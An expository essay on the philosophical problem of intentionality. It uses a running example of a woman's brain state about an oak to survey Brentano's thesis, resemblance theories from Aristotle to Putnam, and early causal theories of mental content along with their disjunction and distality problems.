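# The problem of intentionality: how a thought comes to be about a thing in the world

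## What does it mean for a thought to be about a tree?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Thoughts, perceptions and desires all have it. A person can think about a tree, see one, or want one in the garden. Philosophers since the late nineteenth century have asked what gives a mental or brain state this property, and what makes the state about one thing rather than another.

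Suppose a woman named Ana looks at an oak, remembers it a year later, and one foggy evening mistakes a lamp-post for a tree. Suppose also that the same brain state, T, a pattern of firing in some group of nerve cells, occurs all three times. Much else in her head will differ between the occasions, since remembering an oak is not much like seeing one, and real brains may have no state that recurs so neatly. T stands for whatever recurs when Ana has a tree in mind.

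T seems to be about trees, yet T is an electrochemical event inside a skull. The oak is forty metres away, or a year in the past, and in the fog there is no tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the difficulty with a belief about a politician. The belief is an internal state of the believer, but it also seems essential to the belief that it concerns somebody else, whom she may never have met. The puzzle is how a state can be in one place and yet depend for its identity on something elsewhere. It also has a practical side. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of a pedestrian who sees an approaching cab and can then hail it or get out of its way, so something inside the pedestrian must fit behaviour to a thing outside. Similarly, Ana walks round the oak, but in the fog she mistakes the lamp-post for a tree and heads towards it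 for shelter.

A representation is a state or thing that stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Philosophers distinguish its vehicle, the physical item (here the pattern of firing), from its content, which is what the item is about. The content determines whether the representation is correct. In the fog, Ana's state has the content that there is a tree over there, but there isn't one, so the state is a misrepresentation. Strictly, T alone is more like a word than a sentence, and the word "tree" is neither true nor false. Ana has a state that can be true or false only when she applies T to the thing in front of her. According to Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), the standard view among those who want a scientific account is that content consists at least partly in truth conditions, the circumstances in which the state would be true.

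A desire, unlike a belief, isn't mistaken when it fails to match the world. If Ana wants an oak in her garden and has none, she has made no mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with two uses of a shopping list. If a shopper's bag does not match the list, the shopper should change the bag, whereas a detective recording what the shopper buys should change the list. Beliefs and perceptions work like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's, but all of them are about something. It is less clear whether every mental state is. John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), held that some forms of nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety are not about anything.

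Intentionality is easily confused with intending and with "intensionality". Intending to do something, as when Ana intends to plant an oak, is only one of many mental states that have intentionality; her memory of the oak has it without her intending anything. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. "Intensionality", with an s, is a logical feature of language. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals, so they have the same extension, but they differ in meaning, or intension. A sentence is intensional if replacing an expression in it with another that has the same extension can make a true sentence false. Sentences about beliefs are often intensional, which is why people confuse the two words.

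### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion starts with *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), by the Austrian philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano. Brentano wanted to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science, and proposed that "every mental phenomenon includes something as object within itself". When we love, we love something, and when we judge, we affirm or deny something. He called this feature "intentional inexistence", a medieval phrase, and added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". On this view, intentionality is the mark of the mental, because all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does.

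Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, argues that in 1874 Brentano used "inexistence" to mean that the object of a mental act exists in the act itself. The word has misled many readers because it sounds like non-existence, and later philosophers often presented Brentano as someone worried about how we can think of unicorns. Brentano thought science could study only appearances, such as colours and sounds, which depend on the mind. On this view, an oak in a field was never the object of a thought, so Brentano was not explaining how a thought comes to be about one.

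By 1911 Brentano had changed his mind. In an appendix published that year, he compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one house is larger than another, both must exist, but when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist while "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Brentano therefore doubted that thinking is really a relation and suggested calling it "quasi-relational". In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane traces today's problem to the tension between these two positions. Ana's case belongs to the later setting, in which the oak exists whether or not anyone looks at it, and the problem is to explain what makes T about that oak.

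### How aboutness differs from ordinary physical relations

The object of a thought need not exist. Ana can look for an oak in a wood that has none, but she cannot lean against an oak there. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm made the same point in *Perceiving* (1957), using the example of Diogenes, the ancient philosopher who lived in a tub. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if none existed, but he could sit in his tub only if the tub existed.

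This is a problem for the most natural view, that thinking about a thing is just standing in some relation to it. In Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, one speaker defends this "Naive View" and the other objects that we can think about Santa Claus, who doesn't exist. The defender replies that thoughts about Santa Claus have no content. But thinking that Santa Claus is jolly is different from thinking that Pegasus is jolly, and it is hard to see how the two thoughts could differ if neither had any content. The defender can fall back on two kinds of intentionality, one for real things and one for the rest, but this divides a phenomenon that seems the same from the inside.

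A second peculiarity is that a thought picks out its object under one description and not another. Suppose the oak is also the oldest living thing in the county, but Ana doesn't know this. She can think that the oak is losing its leaves without thinking that the oldest living thing in the county is losing its leaves. By contrast, if lightning strikes the oak, it also strikes the oldest living thing in the county. Chisholm's example was Eisenhower. Most people in 1944 knew that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man.

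Thoughts can also be wrong, and most theories of intentionality have difficulty explaining how. When Ana takes the lamp-post for a tree, light leaves the lamp-post, scatters in the fog and reaches her retinas, her nerve cells fire, and T occurs. Each event causes the next according to the laws of physics, and T is a mistake only if it has a content that the lamp-post doesn't fit. So something other than what caused T on this occasion has to determine what T is about.

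Chisholm hoped to turn such features into a test for sentences that report mental states. A sentence counts as intentional if, for instance, neither it nor its denial implies that the thing named exists. The test works for "looks for" and "believes", but less well elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that he did, although knowing is surely about something. Plain seeing fits even less well, because anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, since Ajar was Gary's pen name. And in statements of natural law, much as in belief reports, replacing a term with another that applies to the same things can make a true statement false, although laws are not about anything in Brentano's sense. It therefore seems better to treat these features as symptoms of aboutness than as a definition of it. Crane also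 objects on historical grounds that Brentano's claim concerned mental phenomena, not the verbs used to report them.

### Road signs, smoke and sentences

Many things outside the mind are about something. A road sign with a picture of a tree on it may warn drivers of low branches. The sign is painted metal, and it has this content because a highway authority assigned it and drivers know the convention. Such content is called derived. Chisholm quotes the philosopher Moritz Schlick's remark that meaning "must be bestowed upon" a sentence, and this is also true of the sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* makes the same point about pictures and about words, which are mere sounds until a speaker or a community gives them a meaning.

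T seems different, because nobody assigned it a meaning and nobody reads it until neuroscientists come along. If T is about trees, its content is underived, meaning that T has it without anyone having assigned or interpreted it. Some philosophers argue that some states must have underived content. Suppose that every state got its content from an interpreter. The interpreter would have to take the state to mean something, and that taking is itself a state with content, which would need its own interpreter, and so on without end. Ryder gives a version of this regress that starts from a thermometer. The user's thoughts can explain why the height of the alcohol stands for a temperature, but the same kind of explanation does not work for the content of those thoughts.

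The regress shows only that something must have underived content if anything has content at all, and that something need not be T. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputes the sharp contrast between original and derived intentionality because, he argues, the supposedly original intentionality of minds is itself a product of natural selection. Most theories of intentionality still rely on the contrast and are meant to explain states like T.

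In *Meaning* (1957), the British philosopher Paul Grice drew a related distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. His example of natural meaning is "Those spots mean measles". If the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots did not mean measles. His example of non-natural meaning is "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". The rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and half the seats are empty. Somebody also meant something by the rings, or should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. And we can put what the rings mean in quotation marks, but not what the spots mean.

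Smoke means fire in the natural sense, and the rings in a tree stump can mean the tree's age in the same way. Martínez notes that a tree that has survived severe droughts and fires may have fewer rings than years. In that case the count does not naturally mean the age a visitor infers from it, and the error is in the visitor's inference. A sentence, by contrast, can be false and keep its meaning. If Ana points at a lamp-post in the fog and says "That's a tree", her words still mean that it is a tree.

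T doesn't fit comfortably into either natural or non-natural meaning. Its content isn't natural meaning, because T can be false and smoke can't. But Grice explained non-natural meaning through what people mean, and nobody means anything by T. To mean something by a remark is, roughly, to intend it to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Grice's account may well explain how Ana's sentence gets its content from her mind, but it takes the content of her mind for granted, because intentions and beliefs are already about things. We still need to find something that, like a sentence, can be false but, like smoke, doesn't depend on interpreters.

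### What a naturalistic theory may use

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a naturalistic theory of content as one that specifies, in non-intentional terms, the conditions under which a state has the content it does. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared the task to baking a mental cake "using only physical yeast and flour". Such a theory may appeal to things like causes, laws, probabilities, evolutionary history, the effects of learning, and the physical structure of the brain. It may appeal to beliefs, intentions, meanings and interpretations only if it has already explained them in non-intentional terms.

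An explanation of aboutness can presuppose aboutness in ways that are hard to spot. Chisholm considered the proposal that one thing is a sign of another if the first makes an animal ready for the second, or makes the animal behave appropriately to the second. These phrases sound behavioural, but an animal can be ready for food that never comes, so readiness already involves the kind of aboutness that the proposal was meant to explain.

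Chisholm's discussion of an early proposal by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap shows most clearly how an explanation of aboutness can become circular. Carnap suggested that what a word covers, for a given speaker, is set by the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm imagines Karl, a German speaker, who mistakes a fox for a dog and says "Hund". Karl was willing to apply the word to the fox, so the fox meets the condition, and "Hund" covers at least one fox. One might count only the condition that objects usually meet when Karl applies the word. But suppose that Karl believes in unicorns and has only once thought he saw one, when the animal was actually a horse. Then "Einhorn", the German for unicorn, covers the horse. The obvious repair is to say that Karl must *believe* the object meets the condition. This gives the right answers, but belief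 is itself a state with content, so the account can't explain belief through the use of words without circularity.

This kind of circularity defeats the explanation, because the question is how anything comes to have content in a world whose basic constituents have none, and a circular answer starts with something that already has it. Circular definitions are harmless in a dictionary because the reader already understands some of the words. A theory can also become circular through its choice of conditions. Suppose it says that T is about whatever causes it when conditions are good. If "good" means "good for recognising trees", the theorist has taken "a peek" at the content in advance, as Ryder says of a similar move.

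A theory must also give roughly the right answers. Ryder asks that it not make us generally and radically mistaken about what we and other people are thinking. Without that requirement, a theory would be easy to produce, since one could simply say that every mental state has the content that Bozo is a clown. In Ana's case, T should turn out to be about trees, rather than about "trees or lamp-posts", even though both produce it (the disjunction problem).

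There are alternatives to this project. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine agreed with Chisholm that no one can translate talk of beliefs and meanings into other terms. He argued that we must either accept such talk as indispensable and give up the view that everything is physical, or keep that view and treat the talk as baseless. Eliminative materialists choose the second option and deny that there are beliefs. Some other philosophers accept aboutness as a basic feature of the world. Others ground it in what it is like to be in a conscious state, an idea called phenomenal intentionality. Naturalists want to hold that Ana has thoughts and is wholly physical, and they can answer Quine only by producing a theory of aboutness that works.

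### Why any content, and why this content?

We need to explain two things about T. The first is why it has any content at all, when so much else in Ana's head has none. Martínez observes that cognitive scientists call some neural activity a representation but would not say the same of the colour of neurons or the state of a single ion channel (a tiny gate in a nerve cell's membrane). They would like a principled way to tell these cases apart. The second is why T is about trees and not about oaks, plants, tall dark shapes or days of the week.

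Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, criticizes philosophers and scientists for confusing the question of what makes something function as a representation with the question of what it represents, or for ignoring the first question. Suppose someone shows that Ana's brain uses T to steer her around trunks and towards shade. That is some reason to call T a representation, but it leaves open whether T stands for trees or just for large obstacles with shade underneath. Now suppose someone finds that T precisely matches trees but not lamp-posts. That match could exist even if T did nothing in Ana's brain, in which case it is doubtful that T would represent anything to her.

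Ramsey concludes that some theories that look like rivals may answer different questions and so be compatible. Martínez reports that many theorists treat the questions as fairly independent, while others, such as Nicholas Shea, think we have to address them together. The case for doing so is that what T does for Ana may also be part of what makes T about trees.

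## Is a thought about a tree because it is like the tree?

The oldest answer is that Ana's thought is about a tree because something in her mind is like a tree. On this view, thoughts work like pictures, and we can usually find out what a drawing is of by looking at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories "formal" because they explain what a state is about by the state's own features. It says they also help explain how someone like Ana can compare oaks and birches and predict what each will do in autumn, since something in her thought would match each kind of tree.

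### Forms and images

Aristotle's version relies on form, an idea he took from Plato and altered. A thing's form gives it a quality, such as redness, or makes it the kind of thing it is, while its matter is what it is made of. In *De Anima*, Aristotle held that a sense receives "the sensible forms of things without the matter", as wax takes the shape of a seal but none of its metal. When Ana looks at the oak, her sight takes on its colour and shape but not its wood.

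Thomas Aquinas developed this theory in the thirteenth century. He held that a form can exist in two ways. Green exists in the oak's leaves in the ordinary way and makes them green. It exists in Ana's senses in another way, so she sees green without turning green. Her intellect can likewise take on the essence of a tree. The philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson, who learned this psychology at Catholic schools, recalls in *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas* that it did not imply that someone thinking of a cat had an actual cat in their head. On this theory, the same form is present in both the tree and the mind. This is a much closer tie than the one between a portrait and its sitter, so strictly the theory is not about resemblance between two items.

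Science gave up forms in the seventeenth century, and John Locke and David Hume spoke instead of ideas, which they treated largely as images. For Hume, an idea is a copy of an impression, the state a person is in while seeing or feeling something, and differs from it only in having less "force and vivacity". Ana's memory of the oak is then a fainter version of her seeing it. On Jacobson's reading, Hume meant this literally, so an idea of a triangle is itself triangular. This would explain why he denied that anyone can have an idea of a triangle in general, since a triangular idea must have either equal or unequal angles. Similarly, an image of a tree must be of a leafy tree or a bare one. Hume's solution was that one image can serve for all trees because of how the mind uses it, together with a word. But then Ana's thought is about trees in general more because of how she uses the image than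 because of what it resembles.

Jacobson also argues that these philosophers used "represent" in a different sense from philosophers today. On this reading, an experience of a red triangle was an instance of redness, much as a paint sample is, and was not *about* redness. Hume's ideas copy impressions, which are also in the mind, so even a perfect copy would connect Ana's thought only to her own experience. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume may therefore have been answering a somewhat different question, as Brentano was in 1874. As answers to today's question, their theories face what we can call the similarity problem: a brain state is nothing like a tree, and even if it were, that wouldn't make it about one.

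### A brain state is not green, tall or woody

Unlike the oak, T is inside Ana's skull, has no bark or leaves, and is not twenty metres tall. If likeness means sharing properties, T is hardly like the oak in the ways that matter.

A follower of Aquinas can reply that the form of the oak is in Ana in the other way, which doesn't turn anything into an oak. But they then need to explain what this other way is. If having the form in this way is just being in a state about oaks, the theory has redescribed aboutness without explaining it. A recent defence of likeness has the same difficulty. Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, argues that the felt character of an experience, not the nerve cells, resembles the object. When Jane looks at a black cube, her experience has "cube-ishness". Ott grants that an experience cannot be cubical in the way a cube is,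 and admits that the alternative remains obscure.

Locke held that our ideas of shape, size and motion resemble qualities in bodies, but that our ideas of colour, taste and smell resemble nothing in them. George Berkeley rejected even the first kind of resemblance. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he held that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". Suppose that Ana's idea of the oak copies something outside her mind. If she can perceive that thing, then it is an idea too, because Berkeley thought that we perceive only ideas. If she can't, then the claim of likeness makes no sense, since a colour cannot be like something invisible, nor hardness like something that nobody can touch. Berkeley concluded that trees are themselves collections of ideas in the mind, so Ana's idea can resemble the oak after all.

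Berkeley's argument that an idea can be like nothing but another idea relies on the premise that we perceive only ideas. Naturalists reject that premise, and without it the argument fails, because a thing in the mind and a thing outside it might still share some property. But defenders of likeness still have to say in what respect a neural state and a tree can be alike, and colour and size won't do. The most promising candidate is structure, which a map can share with a town without looking much like it.

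### Descartes on words and engravings

Descartes, writing before Locke and Berkeley, questioned whether representing requires likeness at all. In the *Optics* (1637), he criticised philosophers who believed that objects send small images of themselves into the brain. Their only reason, he thought, was that a painting easily makes us think of what it shows, so they expected the senses to work through little paintings in the head. But words also make us think of things, and they don't resemble what they signify. Even engravings resemble their subjects very little. With some ink on paper, an engraver can show us forests, towns, battles and storms, and only the shapes on the paper resemble anything in those scenes. Even the shapes are not accurate, because under the rules of perspective an oval often represents a circle better than another circle would. An engraving may therefore be a better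 image for being less like its object.

Descartes accepted that light forms a picture in the eye and that the picture "still bears some resemblance" to the objects when it reaches the brain. But he denied that we see by means of this resemblance, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain" to look at it. If there were, we would still have to explain how those eyes see. In his view, the movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul. He pointed out that people struck in the eye see sparks even in a dark place. Although a blow is nothing like a spark, it moves the fibres of the optic nerve as a bright light would.

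Later writers nevertheless often counted Descartes among the picture theorists. Hickerson (2005), in *Getting the Quasi-Picture*, considers this a mistake and says the label fits Thomas Hobbes or Pierre Gassendi better. According to Ben-Yami (2023), in *The Development of Descartes' Idea of Representation by Correspondence*, Descartes was the first to hold that what represents an object in perception need only correspond to it, not resemble it. Ben-Yami traces the idea to Descartes' mathematics. In notes from around 1619 to 1620, Descartes described a hinged instrument with sliding rulers that formed a series of similar triangles. If the first length along the arms was 1 and the second was x, the next two had to be x² and x³. To solve x³ = x + 2, he opened the arms until the length x³ exceeded the length x by 2, and then measured x. The lengths represented numbers without resembling them.

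Ben-Yami doubts that Descartes thought of words as representations. On this reading, words in a similar passage of *The World* only illustrate that an effect need not be like its cause. But whatever Descartes intended, the word "tree" is about trees and looks nothing like one. Representing therefore doesn't require likeness, so T's being unlike an oak doesn't refute naturalism.

These examples remove an objection to naturalism, but they don't explain what makes T about trees if likeness doesn't. Words and engravings have derived content. They can be about things they don't resemble because people make them and know how to read them, but nobody reads T. Descartes relied on a soul, and on nature having "ordained" which movements give the soul which sensations, but a naturalist can't appeal to a soul.

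### Why likeness is not enough

Even if Ana did have a good likeness of an oak in her head, it might not be about the oak, because likeness and aboutness are different relations. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman noted that everything is most like itself, yet hardly anything represents itself. Likeness also runs both ways, while representation usually doesn't. A painting may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke doesn't represent the painting.

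Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, added everyday examples of likeness without representation. One dime is not a picture of another, and a girl does not represent her twin sister. He also argued that likeness doesn't turn a thing that already refers to something into a picture of it. If a page begins and ends with the phrase "the final seven words on this page", the first occurrence refers to the second and is as much like it as possible, but isn't a picture of it. Goodman's point was about pictures, but the example also applies to aboutness in general. The opening phrase would still refer to the last seven words if they were completely different, so its likeness to them has nothing to do with its being about them.

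Likeness is also far too common. Any two things share some property, so if one shared property is enough, everything is like everything else. If two things have to share all their properties, nothing is like anything else. Goodman showed that we also can't find what T is most like by counting shared properties, if a property is just the class of things that have it, because every pair of things then shares the same number. In a world that contains only T, the oak and the lamp-post, T and the oak belong together to two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. T and the lamp-post also belong together to two, so T is exactly as much like the lamp-post as it is like the oak. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in a class or out of it.

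The obvious reply is that most of these classes are mere lists and don't correspond to real properties. Ott makes this reply to a similar theorem, and counts only intrinsic properties, the ones that a thing has regardless of what goes on outside it. But we still have to decide how much each property matters. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may group the bags by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Ott suggests that the important properties are those that capture our attention. He can say this because he sets naturalism aside, but a naturalist can't, because attending to something is already a state with intentionality. A naturalist could say instead that Ana's senses detect some features and not others, and give some of them more weight. That seems right, but then what T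 is about depends partly on how her sensory system works, and not on likeness alone.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the medieval philosopher William of Ockham raised a different difficulty, that resemblance is ambiguous in a way that thought is not. Suppose that Ana's oak stands by a gate, and that an exactly similar oak, which she has never seen, stands in the next county. An image of one oak resembles both equally, yet when Ana remembers the oak by the gate, she isn't remembering the other one. The philosopher Dennis Stampe made the point in 1977 with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks no more like Judy than like Trudy, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a greater likeness to Judy can't be what makes it a photograph of her. It could even be a bad photograph that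 hardly looks like her. It seems to be of Judy because she played the right part in producing it, which led Stampe to a causal theory of representation.

Resemblance also gives the wrong result for general thoughts. T is supposed to be about trees, so an image that fits many trees is suitable. But an image of a spreading oak is much more like a plastic oak than like a birch sapling, even though only the sapling is a tree.

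Images also leave open what is happening in them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described a picture of an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. The picture might look just the same if he were sliding downhill in that position, and Wittgenstein suggested that a Martian might describe it that way. If Ana thinks the man is climbing when he is sliding, she is wrong, but the picture fits both cases. A film would show which he was doing, and experience is more like a film than a photograph. But a film of the oak shedding its leaves fits several different thoughts: that the oak is losing its leaves, that a plant is changing, and that the oldest living thing in the county is losing its leaves. Ana may have one of these thoughts without the others.

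### An ant in the sand and a planet without trees

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with one of the best-known cases against likeness. An ant crawling across sand leaves a line that, by chance, curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would say that the ant hasn't drawn a picture of Churchill. It has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it didn't intend to depict anything. We can see the line as a picture of Churchill, but we are the ones treating it as a picture.

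So likeness isn't sufficient for representation. It isn't necessary either, because the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents Churchill without looking like him. Putnam added that if the ant had traced the letters of the name by chance, they wouldn't have been about Churchill either. The natural explanation in both cases is that the ant doesn't intend to represent Churchill. But intending to represent him requires being able to think about him, which is the ability we wanted to explain.

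Putnam's second case is meant to show that mental images, like lines in sand, are not about things by their very nature. In this case, human beings live on a planet where they have never seen or imagined a tree, perhaps because the only vegetable life there is mould. A passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of a tree. The inhabitants wonder whether it shows a building, a canopy or some kind of animal, but they never come near the truth. One of them then forms a mental image of the picture that is exactly like an image one of us might have of a tree. In Putnam's view, this image does not represent a tree. It represents only the strange object, whatever that is, that the picture shows.

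Putnam changed the story to answer the objection that the images are still linked to trees, because a real tree may have led to the picture and the picture led to the image. In the new version, the "picture" was accidentally made by spilled paint, and the spaceship comes from a planet that also has no trees. The inhabitants may still have images exactly like ours, but these no more represent trees than the ant's line represents Churchill.

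If we accept these verdicts, likeness alone, however close, cannot make an image be about trees. The second case also rules out anything else in the image itself, since the image in the inhabitant's mind is the same as ours in every way that either person could notice. Putnam called the opposite view, that representations have a built-in connection with what they represent, a magical theory of reference.

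Someone who grounds content in experience could still say that the inhabitant's image has a content of its own, such as a thing with a thick upright stem and a ragged green top. The image would then be accurate of many trees even though the inhabitant has no idea of a tree. Putnam's story doesn't refute this, because it concerns only whether the image represents a tree. The story also doesn't establish that what is missing is a cause. In the first version, causes may well lead from a real tree to the image, and Putnam still thought that the image didn't represent a tree. So if causes matter, they have to be of the right kind. Likeness could also still be part of what is sufficient, even though it isn't sufficient by itself.

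### Likeness as one condition among several

Defenders of likeness rely on this last possibility. Ott, much like Ramsey, distinguishes what makes a state a representation from what makes it represent one thing rather than another, and uses likeness only to explain the latter. On this view, most things that resemble each other, such as two cars, don't represent each other because neither is a representation. The distinction also answers the objection that likeness runs both ways. Jane's experience can represent the cube without the cube representing her experience, because only the experience is a representation.

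Something else must then make a state a representation. Ott, drawing on Descartes and the philosopher Katalin Farkas, suggests that it is the way experiences hang together and change in an orderly way as we move. When Ana walks round the oak, one side passes out of view and another comes into view, which is partly why she takes herself to be seeing a thing outside her. A reader who commented on Jacobson's essay proposed instead that a representation must both resemble its object and be *supposed* to resemble it, as a scale model is, whether because somebody designed it to or because some other process selected it for that. The commenter saw that this isn't enough either. Suppose a city dweller who hates tall buildings trims a hedge so that it exactly hides the skyline. The hedge is supposed to match the skyline, but it doesn't represent it. The commenter thought it would also need the right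 kind of use, such as guiding action or filling in missing information.

A theory based on likeness must also allow for mistakes. If a state is about whatever it resembles, it is hard to see how it could misrepresent that thing. Ott answers that likeness can be partial. In the fog, Ana's experience matches the lamp-post in position, height and upright outline, but she also seems to see a crown of branches that isn't there. The matching features can make the experience about the lamp-post, and the branches make it inaccurate. This works fairly well until we add a real tree a few metres to the left, hidden by the fog, with exactly the branches Ana seems to see. Her experience may now be more like the tree than the lamp-post, yet she is still mistaken about the lamp-post. The obvious reason is that the light reaching her eyes comes from the lamp-post. Similarly, Ott himself says that if a hallucination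 happens to match the scene, we might still deny that it is an accurate perception, because the scene didn't cause it.

The twins are a harder problem, since likeness was supposed to settle which thing a state is about. Ott points out that we rarely experience a single shape alone. Ana saw the oak together with the gate, the hill behind it and the changing light, and far fewer places match all of that over several minutes than match one glimpse of a tree. But this only makes a perfect match less likely. Ott grants that one experience could in principle fit more than one environment, and thinks that anyone who bases content on what the subject can notice must accept this too. That seems hard to defend in the case of memory. Even if the other county had the same gate and hill, Ana would still be remembering the oak she saw.

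## Is it about the tree because a tree caused it?

When Ana remembers the oak by the gate, she isn't remembering an identical oak in the next county. A natural explanation is that seeing the oak by the gate caused her memory, and she has never seen the other one. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called the simplest version of this idea the "crude causal theory", on which T means "tree" if trees cause T.

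*Covariance II*, a chapter of Robert Cummins's *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), sets the theory out in two parts. Each occurrence of a mental symbol is about whatever caused it, while the symbol in general stands for the property whose instances reliably cause it. When Ana sees the oak, the first part makes that occurrence of T about that oak, and the second gives T its general meaning, "tree". If both parts worked, they would also explain her mistake in the fog, because she would be applying a symbol that means "tree" to the lamp-post that caused it.

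The theory avoids the similarity problem, because an effect needn't resemble its cause. A pattern of firing can be an effect of an oak without being green, tall or woody. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Jerry Fodor (1984) lists other advantages over likeness. One thing can cause another without being caused by it, so the theory doesn't imply that the oak represents Ana's thought. Causation also holds between particular things. If one tiger made a set of prints, another tiger didn't, however much the two look alike. And likeness may depend on who is judging it, but Fodor thinks that doubting whether causation is objective means doubting whether there is a natural order at all. The title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske were both working on the idea. Stampe used the photograph of the twins to argue for a causal theory.

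Fodor believed that some version of the causal theory was the best hope for a naturalistic theory of content. But the crude version, which says that a thought is about whatever causes it, can't be right, because a thought about a tree has many causes and isn't about most of them.

### A hundred encounters

Suppose someone records a hundred things Ana comes across and whether each one causes T. The figures are invented.

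| What Ana meets | Encounters | Encounters that cause T | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Lamp-posts | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Other things | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 23% |

The four lamp-posts that caused T were the ones Ana saw in fog. We want to say that T means "tree" and that Ana was wrong four times. But trees caused only 19 of the 23 occurrences of T, or about 83%, whereas things that were either trees or lamp-posts caused all 23. If T means whatever it goes with most reliably, it should mean "tree or lamp-post", and Ana was right all four times. This is called the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". The same reasoning would add anything else that ever causes T to its meaning, so on the crude theory Ana can never mistake anything for a tree.

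Six of the ten lamp-posts didn't cause T, so one might reply that lamp-posts don't cause it *reliably*. Cummins answers that we can make the connection reliable by describing the case in more detail. Perhaps lamp-posts of that height, at that distance and in fog that thick, cause T every time. People can also make the same mistake consistently. Someone who always takes shrews for mice has a state that shrews reliably cause, and we still want to say that this person is wrong about shrews.

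Fodor traces the difficulty to the causal approach itself. A theory of content has to say what would make a state true and allow that this condition might not hold. But if the condition is whatever caused the state, it must hold, because only what actually happens can cause anything. So a state would have a truth condition only when it was true. Fodor says that causal theories have to explain how false belief is possible, a question he calls "Plato's problem".

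The twentieth tree, which didn't cause T, raises the opposite difficulty. If T stands for the things that cause it, the theory has to explain why T stands for all trees and not just for the nineteen, or for trees in plain view. Cummins answers on the causal theorist's behalf that any tree *would* cause T if it had a fair chance. But a fair chance seems to require that Ana pay attention to the tree and draw the right conclusions from what she knows about trees. Attention, knowledge and conclusions already have content, so a theory that uses them to explain content is circular.

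### The light, the retina and the acorn

The oak causes T indirectly. It reflects light, the light forms a pattern on Ana's retinas, signals travel along her optic nerves, and T occurs. The earlier steps also cause T, so the crude theory gives no reason to say that T is about the tree rather than the light or the retinal pattern. This is the distality problem. The chain also runs back beyond the oak, to the sun that lit it and the acorn it grew from, and T isn't about those either.

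Ryder compares T with a car's fuel gauge. The needle shows how much petrol is in the tank, but it does so by responding to the current in a wire. We say the gauge measures petrol because drivers use it for that. No one reads T, so we can't settle its content this way.

To see how this problem differs from the disjunction problem, suppose a single retinal pattern, P, occurred in all 23 encounters that caused T and in none of the other 77. (This is a simplification, since an oak looks different from every side.) Trees and lamp-posts are alternative causes of T, and on a given evening Ana sees one or the other. P isn't an alternative to either, because it occurs whenever either one causes T. Even if we found a way to exclude lamp-posts, we might still be unable to say whether T is about trees or P. If T were about P, Ana would again have been right in the fog, since P occurred then too.

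That would be an odd thing for T to be about. Ana had thoughts about trees before she knew she had retinas, and she walks towards the oak when she wants shade. These facts make us more confident that T is about the tree, but they don't yet explain why it is.

T can have stranger causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions LSD, brain tumours, electrodes placed in the right spot, and random quantum fluctuations in nerve cells, any of which might produce T with no tree or lamp-post in sight. A question can also cause T. If someone asks Ana "What does an acorn grow into?", she thinks of an oak, but T isn't about the question.

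The disjunction problem also arises when no one makes a mistake. Ana makes no mistake when she hears the question and thinks of a tree. Ryder makes the same point with a thought about a bone that leads to a thought about a dog. So even if we could pick out Ana's errors, we would still need a way to exclude causes like these.

### Stampe's normal conditions

Stampe responded in a 1977 paper that a state is about only what causes it under normal conditions, which Stampe called "fidelity conditions". Tree rings are the standard example. In a normal climate a tree adds one ring each year, so twelve rings mean twelve years of growth. After a drought a tree may have fewer rings than its age in years, and Stampe could say that the rings themselves misrepresent its age, not just that whoever counts them makes a mistake.

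For Ana, normal conditions would include daylight, a clear view and a brain free of drugs and electrodes. Since she saw the four lamp-posts in fog, they no longer help determine what T means. We can then say that T means "tree" because trees cause it in normal conditions, and that T is false when a lamp-post causes it in abnormal ones.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the proposal excludes only some of the unwanted causes. Conditions can be perfectly normal when someone asks Ana about acorns. And P occurs on her retinas in daylight just as it does in fog, so the proposal doesn't solve the distality problem.

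Choosing the normal conditions also risks assuming in advance what T is about. Ryder observes that good light helps us recognise a tuba, but we need the dark to recognise stars, so anyone who lists daylight as a normal condition for T has probably already assumed that T is about something like trees.

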